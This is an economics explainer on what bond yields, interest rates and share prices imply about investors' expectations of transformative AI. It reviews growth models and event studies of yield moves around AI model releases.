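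The economist Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, offers a more exact version. Imagine a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Its members gain less and less from each extra horse, and no number of horses would make them as well off as a middle-class American today. New kinds of goods raise that ceiling. In Trammell's model, people spread their spending evenly over all the kinds of goods that exist, and what matters to them is how much they consume of each. If spending and the number of kinds both double, an extra dollar is worth as much as before. The Ramsey rule then becomes

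r = ρ + (g − n)/σ

where n is the growth rate of the range of goods.

Suppose ρ is 1%, σ is 0.5, consumption grows by 2% a year and the range of goods by 1%. The real rate is then 3%. If AI raises consumption growth to 30% and the range of goods still grows by 1%, the rate is 59%. If the range grows by 29% instead, the rate stays at 3% and the boom doesn't show up in bond yields.

Trammell's model also helps explain an old puzzle. People demand a much higher return on shares than on bonds, which suggests that they strongly dislike risk. Yet they save at modest interest rates even though they expect to be richer later, which suggests that they don't much mind uneven spending over time. The standard model uses one number, 1/σ, for both attitudes. With a 3% interest rate, a time preference of 1% and 2% growth, that number appears to be 1. If the range of goods has been growing by 1.5% a year,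 the number is actually 4, and savers seem relaxed about uneven spending only because they expect to have better things to buy.

The difficulty is that the argument needs so many new goods. A range of goods that grows by 29% a year doubles in less than three years, and only goods that do something new count. Trammell gives the example of a loaf of bread twice the usual size, which doesn't count because people could already buy two loaves. Much of the improvement in Decker's televisions may be of this kind. Medicine that added decades of healthy life would be a better candidate, and people who expected to be able to buy it might save much more. But people have been inventing new kinds of goods for centuries, so the past link between expected growth and real rates already includes their effect. Chow and colleagues still found that rates rose by about half a point for each extra point of expected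 growth. For new goods to keep rates from rising when people expect transformative AI, they would have to matter more in an AI boom than they did in earlier booms.

Trammell gives two other reasons money could stay valuable as people grow richer. One is rivalry. Someone whose income tripled overnight might value another dollar very little, but if everyone's income triples over forty years, she still wants more money to keep up with her neighbours. How much this matters depends on the form the rivalry takes. If she cares only about the ratio of her spending to the average, an extra dollar raises that ratio by less and less as the average grows, so the real rate is ρ + g, the same as with log utility. At 30% growth it would be 31%. For a boom of that size not to show up in interest rates, other people's spending would have to make her own needs feel more pressing almost as fast as her income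 rose.

The other is habit. People who expect to develop expensive tastes will want money to pay for them. Habits take time to form, though, so they would weaken the effect of gradual growth more than that of a sudden takeoff.

### Who receives the gains

Most of these calculations treat lenders as one typical person. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has written two papers in which it matters how people divide the gains from AI, with opposite results.

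*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives and growth rises to 30% a year. The wages people used to earn then go to the owners of the AI. Each household's share of AI labour depends on how much capital it owns on that day. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital than average permanently receives 10% more AI labour. This gives every household a reason to buy capital before AI arrives.

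This race raises the interest rate because bondholders get no share of the AI labour. If a bond paid the same return as a machine, every household would want to borrow to buy machines, so the rate has to rise until doing so is no longer attractive. With log utility and a time preference of about 1%, growth raises future AI wages and lowers the value of each dollar at the same pace, so the whole stream of AI wages is worth roughly a century's wages to a household.

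Maresca calculated interest rates for two sets of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and one on Metaculus. The rates are for the first year after people form these beliefs.

| Beliefs about arrival | How households share AI labour | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Equally | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | In proportion to capital | 9.85% | 12.22% |
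| Metaculus | Equally | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | In proportion to capital | 16.34% | 12.47% |

The rows with equal sharing match the model of Chow and colleagues without extinction, in which the prospect of AI mostly affects long-term rates. The race to save raises the one-year rate as well, because AI might arrive next year and a household that waits could miss its chance. Since all households in the model are identical, they save the same amount and nobody gets ahead, so they would be better off if they could agree not to race.

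If Maresca is right about the race, low interest rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect AI soon. But households in the model start by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca concedes is extreme. The result also depends on bonds being useless in the race. If a household's share of AI labour depended on all its wealth, including bonds, then bonds and machines would be equally good ways to compete and would have to pay the same return. The extra saving would then push down the return on both.

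Maresca's second paper, whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution in 2026, drops a different assumption by including people who live on their wages and cannot buy risky investments such as shares. When AI threatens their wages, they save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", according to the paper's description quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. They can buy only safe assets, so they accept very low interest. The safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, a pace at which the Ramsey rule with log utility would give a rate of about 12%. The equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

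A simpler one-year example with log utility shows the conflict between the two groups. A worker sees a 10% chance that AI will halve her income, and an owner of AI capital sees a 10% chance that it will raise his by 30%. Otherwise, both expect their incomes to grow by 1%. The worker would lend even at a real rate of −7.4%, while the owner would want to borrow at any rate below 4.3%. If he could borrow as much as he wanted, he would borrow the worker's savings and bid the rate up towards 4.3%. If lenders limit his borrowing, or he already carries as much risk as he can bear, the worker's fear of losing income sets the rate.

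The two papers differ on who can buy capital. In the first, everyone can, so bonds must pay a high interest rate to attract them. In the second, many people can't, and bonds are their only protection. Maresca writes that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", and theory alone can indeed settle little about how expected AI affects interest rates.

The second paper more directly challenges the use of interest rates to infer AI timelines. It finds that the prospect of transformative AI lowers yields slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. Its weak point is that workers who fear losing their jobs may have little money to put into bonds. People who can't buy shares usually don't own many bonds either, while pension funds, banks and rich families can buy both. As Chow and colleagues argued about the winners from AI, the people with most of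 the wealth have the most influence on the rate. The paper's argument is stronger if well-paid professionals, who do have savings, also come to fear losing their work.

### A savings glut after the boom

The rich can push interest rates down too. In the model of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, workers spend their whole wage, and the owners of capital value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. When the economy has settled down, the owners are content with an interest rate of

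R = ρ − θc

where c is their spending and θ measures how much they value wealth. They also spend exactly what their wealth earns, so c = RW, where W is their wealth. Putting the two together gives

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

In Caballero's model, the interest rate falls as the owners' wealth, W, rises. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the interest rate is 2%. If W then triples, the rate falls to 1%. AI increases the owners' wealth because it does work that people used to do, and the income from that work goes to whoever owns the AI. The return on capital normally falls as companies install more of it, but AI postpones this because AI capital also supplies the extra labour that new machines need. The economy can therefore settle either at a low level of capital with a higher interest rate or at a high level with a lower one.

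The economy needs a period of excessive optimism to reach a state with more capital and a lower interest rate. Investors overestimate the return on AI, share prices rise, companies build quickly, and their demand for funding pushes interest rates up. If investors discover their mistake after companies have built enough, share prices fall but the data centres remain, and the interest rate settles below its old level. Workers end up with higher wages but a smaller share of total income. If investors discover it too early, the economy returns to where it started.

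A long-term bond's yield reflects the average rate expected over its life, so high rates during the building period and low rates afterward can offset each other. Suppose the real rate would be 2.5% without AI, and investors expect 5% for ten years of building followed by 1.25% for the next twenty. The thirty-year average is still 2.5%, so the thirty-year yield doesn't change, but the ten-year yield doubles to 5%.

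In Caballero's model, AI makes the economy permanently larger, but growth stops once the economy reaches its new level. The model therefore doesn't cover the most dramatic forecasts, such as long-run growth of 30% a year. Its low interest rate also depends on how much the rich value wealth they don't intend to spend. Rich people do save a larger share of their income than others do, but that is indirect evidence of how strong this motive would be if their fortunes were several times larger.

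### Bonds that depend on tax revenue

Faster growth also makes the US government a more reliable borrower. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a 2026 post, Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig argue that people who own US government debt are betting on AI, whether they know it or not. The government repays its debt out of future surpluses of taxes over spending. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy, because higher incomes move people into higher tax brackets. Spending barely changes, because the cost of the large health programmes depends mainly on how many people are old.

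Kung and Paron base the sizes of these effects on rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress. Under these rules, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending, which includes pensions and health care, falls by only $43 billion. Applying the rules to faster growth over thirty years, Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 points a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, or about 4% of its $32 trillion market value. An extra half a point would add $6.5 trillion.

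These estimates already include a version of the Ramsey effect. Kung and Paron assume that, in the long run, the real interest rate rises one for one with productivity growth, which makes future surpluses worth less today. Without that assumption, the gain from 0.1 points of growth would be $2.5 trillion.

How far yields would fall is less clear. The post says about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another, and doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is roughly what a 4% price rise means for bonds that are repaid after just under six years on average. The higher one comes with a breakdown based on how yields have reacted to official estimates of what new laws would cost:

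| Source of the 101-point fall | Basis points |
|---|---|
| Lower expected inflation | 39 |
| Lower term premium (the extra yield for lending over a long period) | 44 |
| Higher convenience yield (what investors give up to hold something as safe and easy to sell as a Treasury) | 17 |

Bales (2026) thinks both numbers are too high in *The silent wager*, an analysis for the German development bank KfW. Bales assumes that yields fall 30 basis points for each 0.1 percentage points of added growth, and treats even that as an upper bound because standard theory predicts that higher productivity raises rates. Even with no fall in yields, the debt in Bales's simulation reaches 161% of annual output by 2056 if AI adds 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth, compared with 185% without AI.

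Politicians could easily cancel the effect. Kung and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Disruption from AI could also offset some of the effect. Bove (2026) reports a working paper by economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve in which AI could cut the US deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but disruption would cancel more than half of that. Companies building data centres also compete with the Treasury for lenders. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2026) expects AI-related companies to issue about $300 billion of highly rated bonds this year, mostly long-term, which could add about an eighth as much long-term lending risk to the market as the Treasury does.

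The fiscal channel works best for small changes in growth. At 70 basis points per 0.1 points of growth, one extra point of growth would lower yields by seven percentage points, to far below zero. Once investors regard the debt as completely safe, further growth can't make it safer, but the Ramsey effect keeps increasing with growth. Better public finances could therefore offset the effect of a modest AI boom on bond yields, but not the effect of 30% annual growth.

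### The debate at the Federal Reserve

Central bankers also disagree about how AI affects interest rates, though they have ordinary amounts of growth in mind. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who raised his estimate of the natural rate, expects businesses to borrow more to invest in AI and households to save less because they expect higher wages. Both would raise the natural rate. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, and Stephen Miran, who made the case as a governor in 2025, argue instead that AI lowers production costs, so the economy can expand without overheating. Christensen and Rudebusch explain that this would let the Fed keep real rates lower for some time, which amounts to a lower natural rate.

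The two sides are partly talking about different rates. If AI raises the real rate by half a point and lowers expected inflation by a full point, nominal rates fall by half a point, and Barr is right about the real rate while Warsh is right about inflation. They also agree on some of the timing. According to Blockworks, Warsh expects AI spending to raise measured prices over the next year, before productivity gains bring them down. They mainly disagree about whether demand for funds will still exceed savings once the AI construction is finished, and Caballero's model shows one way it might not.

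Warsh also argues that the Fed shouldn't wait for productivity statistics, because by the time they confirm a boom, the best moment to cut rates will have passed. Bales warns that this is risky, because US consumer prices were rising by 4.2% a year in May 2026 and nobody could yet measure an AI boom in productivity. The argument matters for AI timelines because long-term yields partly reflect where investors think the Fed will set short-term rates. Yields could fall because investors expect Warsh to act on his views about AI, even if the investors don't share those views.

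### What bond yields could tell apart

Some of these explanations would affect bond prices in distinct ways, and the fiscal channel is the easiest to identify. It should lower yields on ordinary Treasuries more than on inflation-linked ones, since part of the fall comes from lower expected inflation. It should also lower Treasury yields relative to yields on the safest company bonds, because the gain goes to the government and not to other borrowers. A fear of growing poorer would lower yields on both Treasuries and those company bonds.

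Caballero's savings glut would make the real rate high for the next several years and low afterwards, so the ten-year yield would be above the thirty-year yield. In the autumn of 2026 the two yields were close, with the thirty-year slightly higher. Maresca's race to own capital would raise even one-year real rates to around 10% or more, and nothing like that has happened.

Uncertainty and unequal gains are hard to distinguish using bonds alone, because both lower real yields by making people save out of fear of a bad future. Maresca's model of fearful workers also predicts an equity premium of more than 20%, which share prices might help to test. The effect of new goods is the hardest to detect. If lenders expected enough of them, bond yields would be the same as if they expected no AI boom, and comparing bonds with one another could not show the difference.

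## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

Several explanations remain possible after comparing bonds with one another, because a yield reflects many things at once. In early October 2026 the ten-year Treasury yield reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002, according to The News International. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thought investors might be anticipating an AI productivity boom. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) blames government deficits, which could also explain a high yield.

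Economists can learn more by measuring how yields change when one kind of news arrives, a method called an event study. Suppose an AI company releases a model and the ten-year yield falls by a tenth of a percentage point over the surrounding weeks. News about jobs, inflation and government borrowing also arrived in those weeks, so the release may not have caused the fall. Over many releases, unrelated news should push yields up about as often as down, so most of its effect cancels out of the average. The average change is then roughly the typical reaction to a release, as long as no other kind of news keeps arriving at the same time.

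The method measures how much a new model surprises investors, not what they already believed. If they were all certain that AI would transform the economy in 2035, a new model that confirmed this would not move yields.

### Thirty releases in three years

Andrews and Farboodi have revised their study several times. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and December 2025. On each date, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major new version of its main AI model. The economists picked these four companies because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers.

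Investors may hear about a model early or take weeks to work out what it implies, so the windows around each release are long. The shorter runs from 15 trading days before the release to 15 after, and the longer from 30 before to 30 after. Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. TIPS yields also fell. When its yield falls by 10 basis points, a bond that makes a single payment in twenty years rises in price by about 2%.

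This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts, whether the new models made investors expect faster growth or fear extinction.

The windows overlap heavily. The longer window covers 61 trading days, so 30 of them would cover 1,830 trading days without overlap, but the whole period has only about 800. In 2025, the four companies released models on 16 dates, and the average trading day fell inside almost four of the longer windows. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three trading days later.

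To separate the effects of releases whose windows overlap, Andrews and Farboodi treat each day's change in yields as a sum of contributions, one from every release whose window includes that day. They assume that each contribution depends only on the number of days before or after the release. Adding up the contributions across the window gives the total effect of a typical release. This method fully separates the effects only if every release affects yields in the same way and on the same schedule. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that this is unlikely, but they prefer an imperfect correction to none.

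### Comparing the falls with chance

Yields move by about 6 basis points on an ordinary day, so they can move a lot in six weeks for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to check whether the falls were larger than chance would produce.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with the same number of random trading days in each calendar year, calculates the "effect" of these fake releases, and repeats this 5,000 times. If 1% of the fake sets show a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 2%, because the test doubles the figure to allow for equally extreme rises. A small p-value means that random dates rarely produce such a result. The test assumes that release dates within a year are as good as random, which would be wrong if one company's release prompts its rivals to release their own sooner.

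The time-shift test accounts for such races. It keeps the release dates fixed, bunching included, and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If yields respond to releases, they should fall more around the release dates in the actual data than in the shifted data. The test assumes that yield changes behave similarly throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last window, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop releases after 7 July 2025, which left 22 of the 30.

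Both tests covered 12 yields, seven on ordinary Treasuries and five on TIPS. Because one of the 12 results may look significant by chance, each test also has a single corrected p-value for the whole set. In the shorter window, this was 0.039 for the permutation test and 0.080 for the time-shift test. In the longer window, the values were 0.132 and 0.150.

Only the first of these four results is significant at the 0.05 level. The simplest correction for testing two windows doubles its p-value to 0.078, so it is no longer significant. One problem with the longer window is that it includes more unrelated news. If yields move randomly by 6 basis points a day, an average over 30 separate windows would typically be off by about 6 basis points for the shorter window and 8.5 for the longer one.

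Neither the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank nor other scheduled news explains the falls. The bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, but the results are similar when the economists leave out any one date. They also drew the fake dates from days with other scheduled news, including Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions, and the falls in long-term yields still stood out around releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress.

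### Releases that moved AGI forecasts earlier

A new model can disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad by checking whether the Metaculus median for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later in the 31 trading days around each release. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. This split is rough, because the median can move when new forecasters join even if nobody has changed their mind.

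Yields fell significantly only around the first group. These are the corrected p-values:

| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 where the AGI date moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 where the AGI date moved earlier | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where the AGI date moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 where the AGI date moved later | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
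| All 30, in order of the change | Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The last row uses the size of each change as well as its direction. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the 30 releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and again by how far yields moved, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. In the shorter window, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.61 for 10- to 20-year Treasuries and TIPS, so yields tended to fall more when forecasters moved their AGI date earlier by a larger amount. In the longer window, it dropped to between 0.15 and 0.25, which could easily be chance.

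The 0.003 probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test treats the 30 releases as separate cases, but OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models between 12 and 18 November 2025. Their six-week windows overlap almost entirely and show nearly the same changes in yields and the Metaculus date, so together they provide little more evidence than one release would.

If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but in the table it didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 encouraging releases and 0.5 points around the other 13. But this probability had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023 and had little room to rise afterwards, so nearly all the evidence comes from the first few releases.

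### Treasuries against TIPS

Yields could have fallen because investors became less worried about extinction or less hopeful about a post-scarcity economy, one so rich that nobody needs more money. Both changes would affect bond prices in the same way, because bondholders would have no use for their payments in either of those futures.

Andrews and Farboodi found a way to test whether such changes in belief fully explained the moves in yields. Suppose an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one each make a single payment in twenty years, and yield 4.5% and 2.5%. They cost 41.5 and 61.0 cents for each dollar promised, a price ratio of 0.679. If investors then lower their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome within twenty years from 10% to 9%, the chance that a bond's owner can use the money rises from 90% to 91%. Each bond is now worth 91/90 of its old price. The prices become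 41.9 and 61.7 cents, and the ratio is still 0.679.

If expected inflation instead falls by 0.05 percentage points a year, the ordinary bond again rises to 41.9 cents, but the inflation-linked bond stays at 61.0, and the ratio rises to 0.686. The ratio therefore distinguishes the two cases even though the ordinary bond's price is the same in both.

Around the AI releases, the ratio rose for bonds of nine years or longer, though the rise was only marginally significant at the shorter end of that range. Changed odds of extinction or post-scarcity therefore cannot be the only cause of the falls in yields. They could be part of it, since the test can't detect anything that moves both bonds in proportion. The direction of the change suggests that investors came to expect slightly lower long-run inflation. That can't be the only cause either, because TIPS yields also fell.

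### What the falls would mean for growth

To turn the falls into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the Ramsey rule in which one typical investor prices all bonds. In that model, the real interest rate for distant years changes by

γ × (change in expected growth) + (change in the annual probability of an extreme outcome)

where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. They used TIPS to estimate the rate investors expected for the second decade ahead and found that it fell by 0.098 percentage points more around a typical release than around other dates. With γ = 2, this could mean that investors expected consumption to grow by 0.049 points a year less than before. Or it could mean that they thought an extreme outcome 0.098 points less likely in each year. A mixture would also fit, such as a cut of 0.02 points in growth and 0.058 in the probability.

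If greater uncertainty about growth had caused the fall in interest rates, rates for more distant years would have fallen more. They fell by almost the same amount for all years, so the paper concludes that uncertainty played little part.

Each of these effects is small, but the total of 30 is hard to believe. If nothing between releases reversed them, investors would have cut expected annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, most of the growth of an economy that expands by 2% a year. The alternative, that the annual probability of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points, is even harder to believe. That probability would have had to start at 2.93% or more, which implies at least a 45% chance over twenty years. It would also have added nearly three points to real interest rates, yet the thirty-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

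The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), relied much more on this model. It found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average around releases in 2023 and 2024. It estimated a larger effect per release, 0.132 points on the annual probability of an extreme outcome, and stated that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effects on growth. It also found, unexpectedly, that yield moves around releases were of ordinary size but tended to be downward. If releases carried important news, yields should have moved more than usual, in either direction.

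Readers took the result as a sign that markets were pessimistic about AI. When Andrews and Farboodi's study reappeared in September 2025 under a title that asked whether markets believe in transformative AI, the blog Marginal Revolution introduced its abstract with the word "No". MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* wrongly reported that bond prices had fallen, when yields had fallen and prices had risen. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) encouraged the pessimistic reading themselves by writing in a newspaper-style article, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, that investors seemed unconvinced AI would bring widespread growth.

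The 2026 version makes the weaker claim that the falls are a sign investors may take transformative AI seriously, and leaves open what they expect from it. Andrews and Farboodi now call some of the model's assumptions implausible, and they discuss theories in which good AI news lowers yields because of who receives the gains, how much the rich save, or how safe government debt becomes. Lustig, Kung and Paron favour the last explanation, which they offered partly in response to the 2025 result. Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against it, since the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases.

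On the 2025 interpretation, investors lowered their growth expectations after seeing better models. If one of the newer theories is right, they may have raised them, and a low real yield would not be evidence against short AI timelines. The event study does not show which interpretation is right, but it makes it harder to assume that bond investors respond to AI as Chow and colleagues describe.

### Models that anyone can download

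All 30 releases were of closed models, which users can reach only through the company that built them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Around the closed releases yields fell, as Andrews and Farboodi had found. Around the open ones they rose.

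| Thirty-year yield, 15 days after release | Closed models | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries | down 13 to 18 basis points | up 11 to 15 | 27 to 30 |
| TIPS | down 7 to 10 | up 7 to 9 | 15 to 18 |

The average effect across both kinds of release was close to zero. If that is the right average, AI releases as a whole did not change investors' expectations about growth or extinction, and the improbable totals disappear.

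The evidence is stronger for the gap between open and closed releases than for the rise in yields around open releases. A gap as wide as the one for Treasuries would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In some of Björkegren's checks, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

Open-weight models usually perform worse than the best closed ones, and many come from China, but neither fact explained why yields moved differently after open and closed releases. Yields moved in much the same way whether a model scored high or low and, among open models, whether or not a Chinese company had made it. Open models may let many more firms build their own AI systems, and those firms may borrow to do it, which would push yields up. Alternatively, investors may think that different people gain from open and closed models. Björkegren doesn't choose between these explanations,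 and allows that the release dates may have coincided with other market movements.

Björkegren found no consistent difference in how yields moved between releases that shifted the Metaculus date earlier and those that shifted it later. This doesn't directly contradict Andrews and Farboodi, who looked only at closed models. Björkegren's estimates for closed models lean the same way as theirs but are very imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around encouraging releases, but the falls were less significant.

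### The neutral rate around AI news

A bond's yield reflects both the interest rates investors expect and compensation for risk, so a fall in yields doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch tried to separate the two in their work on the natural, or neutral, real rate (r*), which central banks use to judge whether their own rate is stimulating or slowing the economy.

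Nobody can observe r*, so Christensen and Rudebusch use four models that estimate it daily from bond prices. Each calculates the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, excluding the extra yield they demand for lending long-term. Two of the models also exclude the extra yield that investors demand because TIPS are harder to sell. The four estimates differ by around a percentage point, but all have risen since their lows in 2020 or 2021, as have estimates from surveys of forecasters.

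Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes that occurred in three-day windows, from the day before an event to the day after.

| Change in r* from its low to September 2025, in basis points | Range of the four models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +96 to +147 | +116 |
| Around 52 pieces of news about government budgets | +17 to +34 | +23 |
| Around 26 AI release dates | −35 to −23 | −28 |
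| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −39 to −6 | −23 |

r* fell by about a quarter of a percentage point in the days around AI releases, although it rose overall. The rise was concentrated between 2021 and 2023, and much of it came before AI was in the news, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022.

Over the 75 trading days in the three-day windows, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by about 97 basis points. The fall in r* can account for between a quarter and a little over a third of that. The rest must have come from investors expecting lower real rates in the next few years, or accepting less compensation for risk. Only the fall in r* bears on Chow and colleagues' argument, which is about the real rate people expect in the long run.

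Since 2020, the ten-year Treasury yield has fallen by about 1 basis point a day in the windows around Federal Reserve meetings, compared with 1.3 around AI releases, while rising on most other days. Christensen and Rudebusch have no explanation for this. A fall in yields around one kind of event may therefore be less unusual than it looks, although permutation tests suggest that the falls around AI releases are larger than the Fed dates alone would produce.

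### Early leaks and missing news

Christensen and Rudebusch also question the six- and twelve-week windows that Andrews and Farboodi use, because a lot of other news arrives in that time and statistical controls may not remove all of its effects. They prefer a three-day window, arguing that investors with money at stake have a strong incentive to work out quickly what a new model means.

Short windows can miss part of the movement because yields start to fall before the release. In the 2026 version of the study, most of the movement happens in the 15 trading days before release, which Andrews and Farboodi attribute to leaks. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and government institutes in Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 in advance. Björkegren notes that bettors on Polymarket began to expect GPT-5 four days before it appeared.

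Leaks could plausibly explain falls in yields a few days before a release, but they are a less plausible explanation for falls two or three weeks before. A handful of testers knew what these models could do, and it would take a great deal of money to move the market for US government debt. Investors may also learn from leaks that a model is coming but not how good it is. If the early falls have some other cause, such as companies releasing models when financial conditions are easing, the tests would still attribute them to AI.

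Choosing the release dates also involves judgment. The 2025 version of the study dated the release of Google's Gemini 2.0 to 11 December 2024, while the 2026 version uses 30 January 2025 for a model in the same family. Christensen and Rudebusch moved the date back to December after checking Google's records. With only 30 releases, a few of these choices can affect whether a result is significant. When Andrews and Farboodi dropped two or three dates at a time, yields still fell around encouraging releases in every case, but for some combinations the falls were no longer significant.

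Model releases are only one kind of AI news, but they probably do give investors new information, since *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that AI-exposed shares beat others around releases. Borrowing announcements have the opposite effect on yields. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes a study of 14 bond issues by five large technology companies since 2023. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days, mostly because of higher real yields.

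Bad news about AI companies can lower yields too. On 15 October 2026 the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points amid a scare about AI, even though two inflation reports were higher than expected (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Three weeks later AI shares fell again, but Brooks found almost no effect on long-term yields. Investors may be reacting to how much AI companies will borrow and spend over the next few years, which can move yields a good deal even if investors don't change when they expect AGI.

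The 2026 releases offer a fairer test than any so far, because Andrews and Farboodi chose their companies, windows and use of Metaculus before they saw how yields moved around those releases. Enough time has also passed to run the time-shift test on all 30 original releases instead of 22.

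## What share prices and AI investment imply

Andrews and Farboodi studied bonds because a bond promises fixed payments, so its price mostly reflects how much investors value future money. A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits, whatever they turn out to be. If investors expect a company's dividends to grow at a rate g forever and discount them at a rate r, the price is

price = next year's dividend / (r − g)

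A share that will pay a $1 dividend next year costs $20 if investors discount at 7% and expect 2% growth. The price rises to $33 if they raise their growth forecast to 4%, or if they instead lower their discount rate to 5%. Someone who sees only the price can't tell which belief changed, and neither belief is about when AGI will arrive.

### Why AI companies' shares are hard to read

*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, is a companion to their 2023 forum post on interest rates. It calls such forecasting "simply futile" and gives four reasons. The most important is that AI might kill everyone, which would make shares worthless. Fear of extinction therefore lowers share prices, while hope of AI profits raises them. Either belief would raise real interest rates, so Chow and colleagues prefer to forecast from bonds.

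The companies that build transformative AI may also not keep the profits. At the time, OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and other companies might promise to give away profits above some threshold. A government might take over a company whose technology had become that important.

The winner may also be a private company. In 2023, investors could have been sure that OpenAI would build transformative AI within a year without any share index showing it, because OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded. The last reason is that faster growth raises both profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

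A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* thought its conclusion was overstated. The commenter argued that chipmakers are mostly publicly traded, are hard for private rivals to displace, and should do well whichever AI company wins. Comparing their shares with the rest of the market would also avoid most of the problem with discount rates, which affect all shares. Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year, roughly what Chow and colleagues had said a long-term bet on rising interest rates could earn.

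That comparison is better than looking at one price, but it needs a baseline. Another commenter pointed out that Nvidia was worth about $400 billion and nobody could say what it would have been worth without hopes of an AI boom. Investors would also pay more for Nvidia if they expected companies to buy many more chips for ordinary chatbots.

Shares may still have one advantage over bonds. A third commenter noted that fund managers earn money by picking shares that beat the others, but no client pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. If so, professional investors will have studied AI companies' prospects much more carefully than the probability of extinction.

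### When faster growth leaves share prices unchanged

Suppose one share represents the whole stock market and pays dividends that start at $1 a year and grow as fast as consumption. Investors have log utility (an elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, of 1) and a time preference of 2%. By the Ramsey rule, they discount at 4% when growth is 2% and at 32% when growth is 30%. In both cases the discount rate exceeds growth by 2 percentage points, so the share price is $50. After ten years, the dividend would be about 16 times as large with 30% growth as with 2% growth, but a dollar would be worth only about a sixteenth as much to investors.

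The price would change with any other elasticity. The table shows the effect of learning that growth will be 30% for ten years and then return to 2%.

| Elasticity (σ) | Discount rate during the boom | Price without the boom | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | $25 | $4 |
| 1 | 32% | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | 17% | $100 | $387 |

Share prices fall if the elasticity is low, because the discount rate then rises by more than growth does, and rise if it is high, because the discount rate then rises by less. Chow and colleagues' working paper states this condition the wrong way round, but gets the direction right in its example, a study of mortgage borrowers that put the elasticity at 0.1. That value would make share prices fall sharply on news of faster growth. Macroeconomists often assume an elasticity below 1 and financial economists one above 1, so economists disagree about whether an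 AI boom would raise or lower share prices overall.

Extinction risk lowers prices at every elasticity because it raises the discount rate without raising dividends. A 1% annual chance of extinction would cut the $50 in the middle row to $33.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

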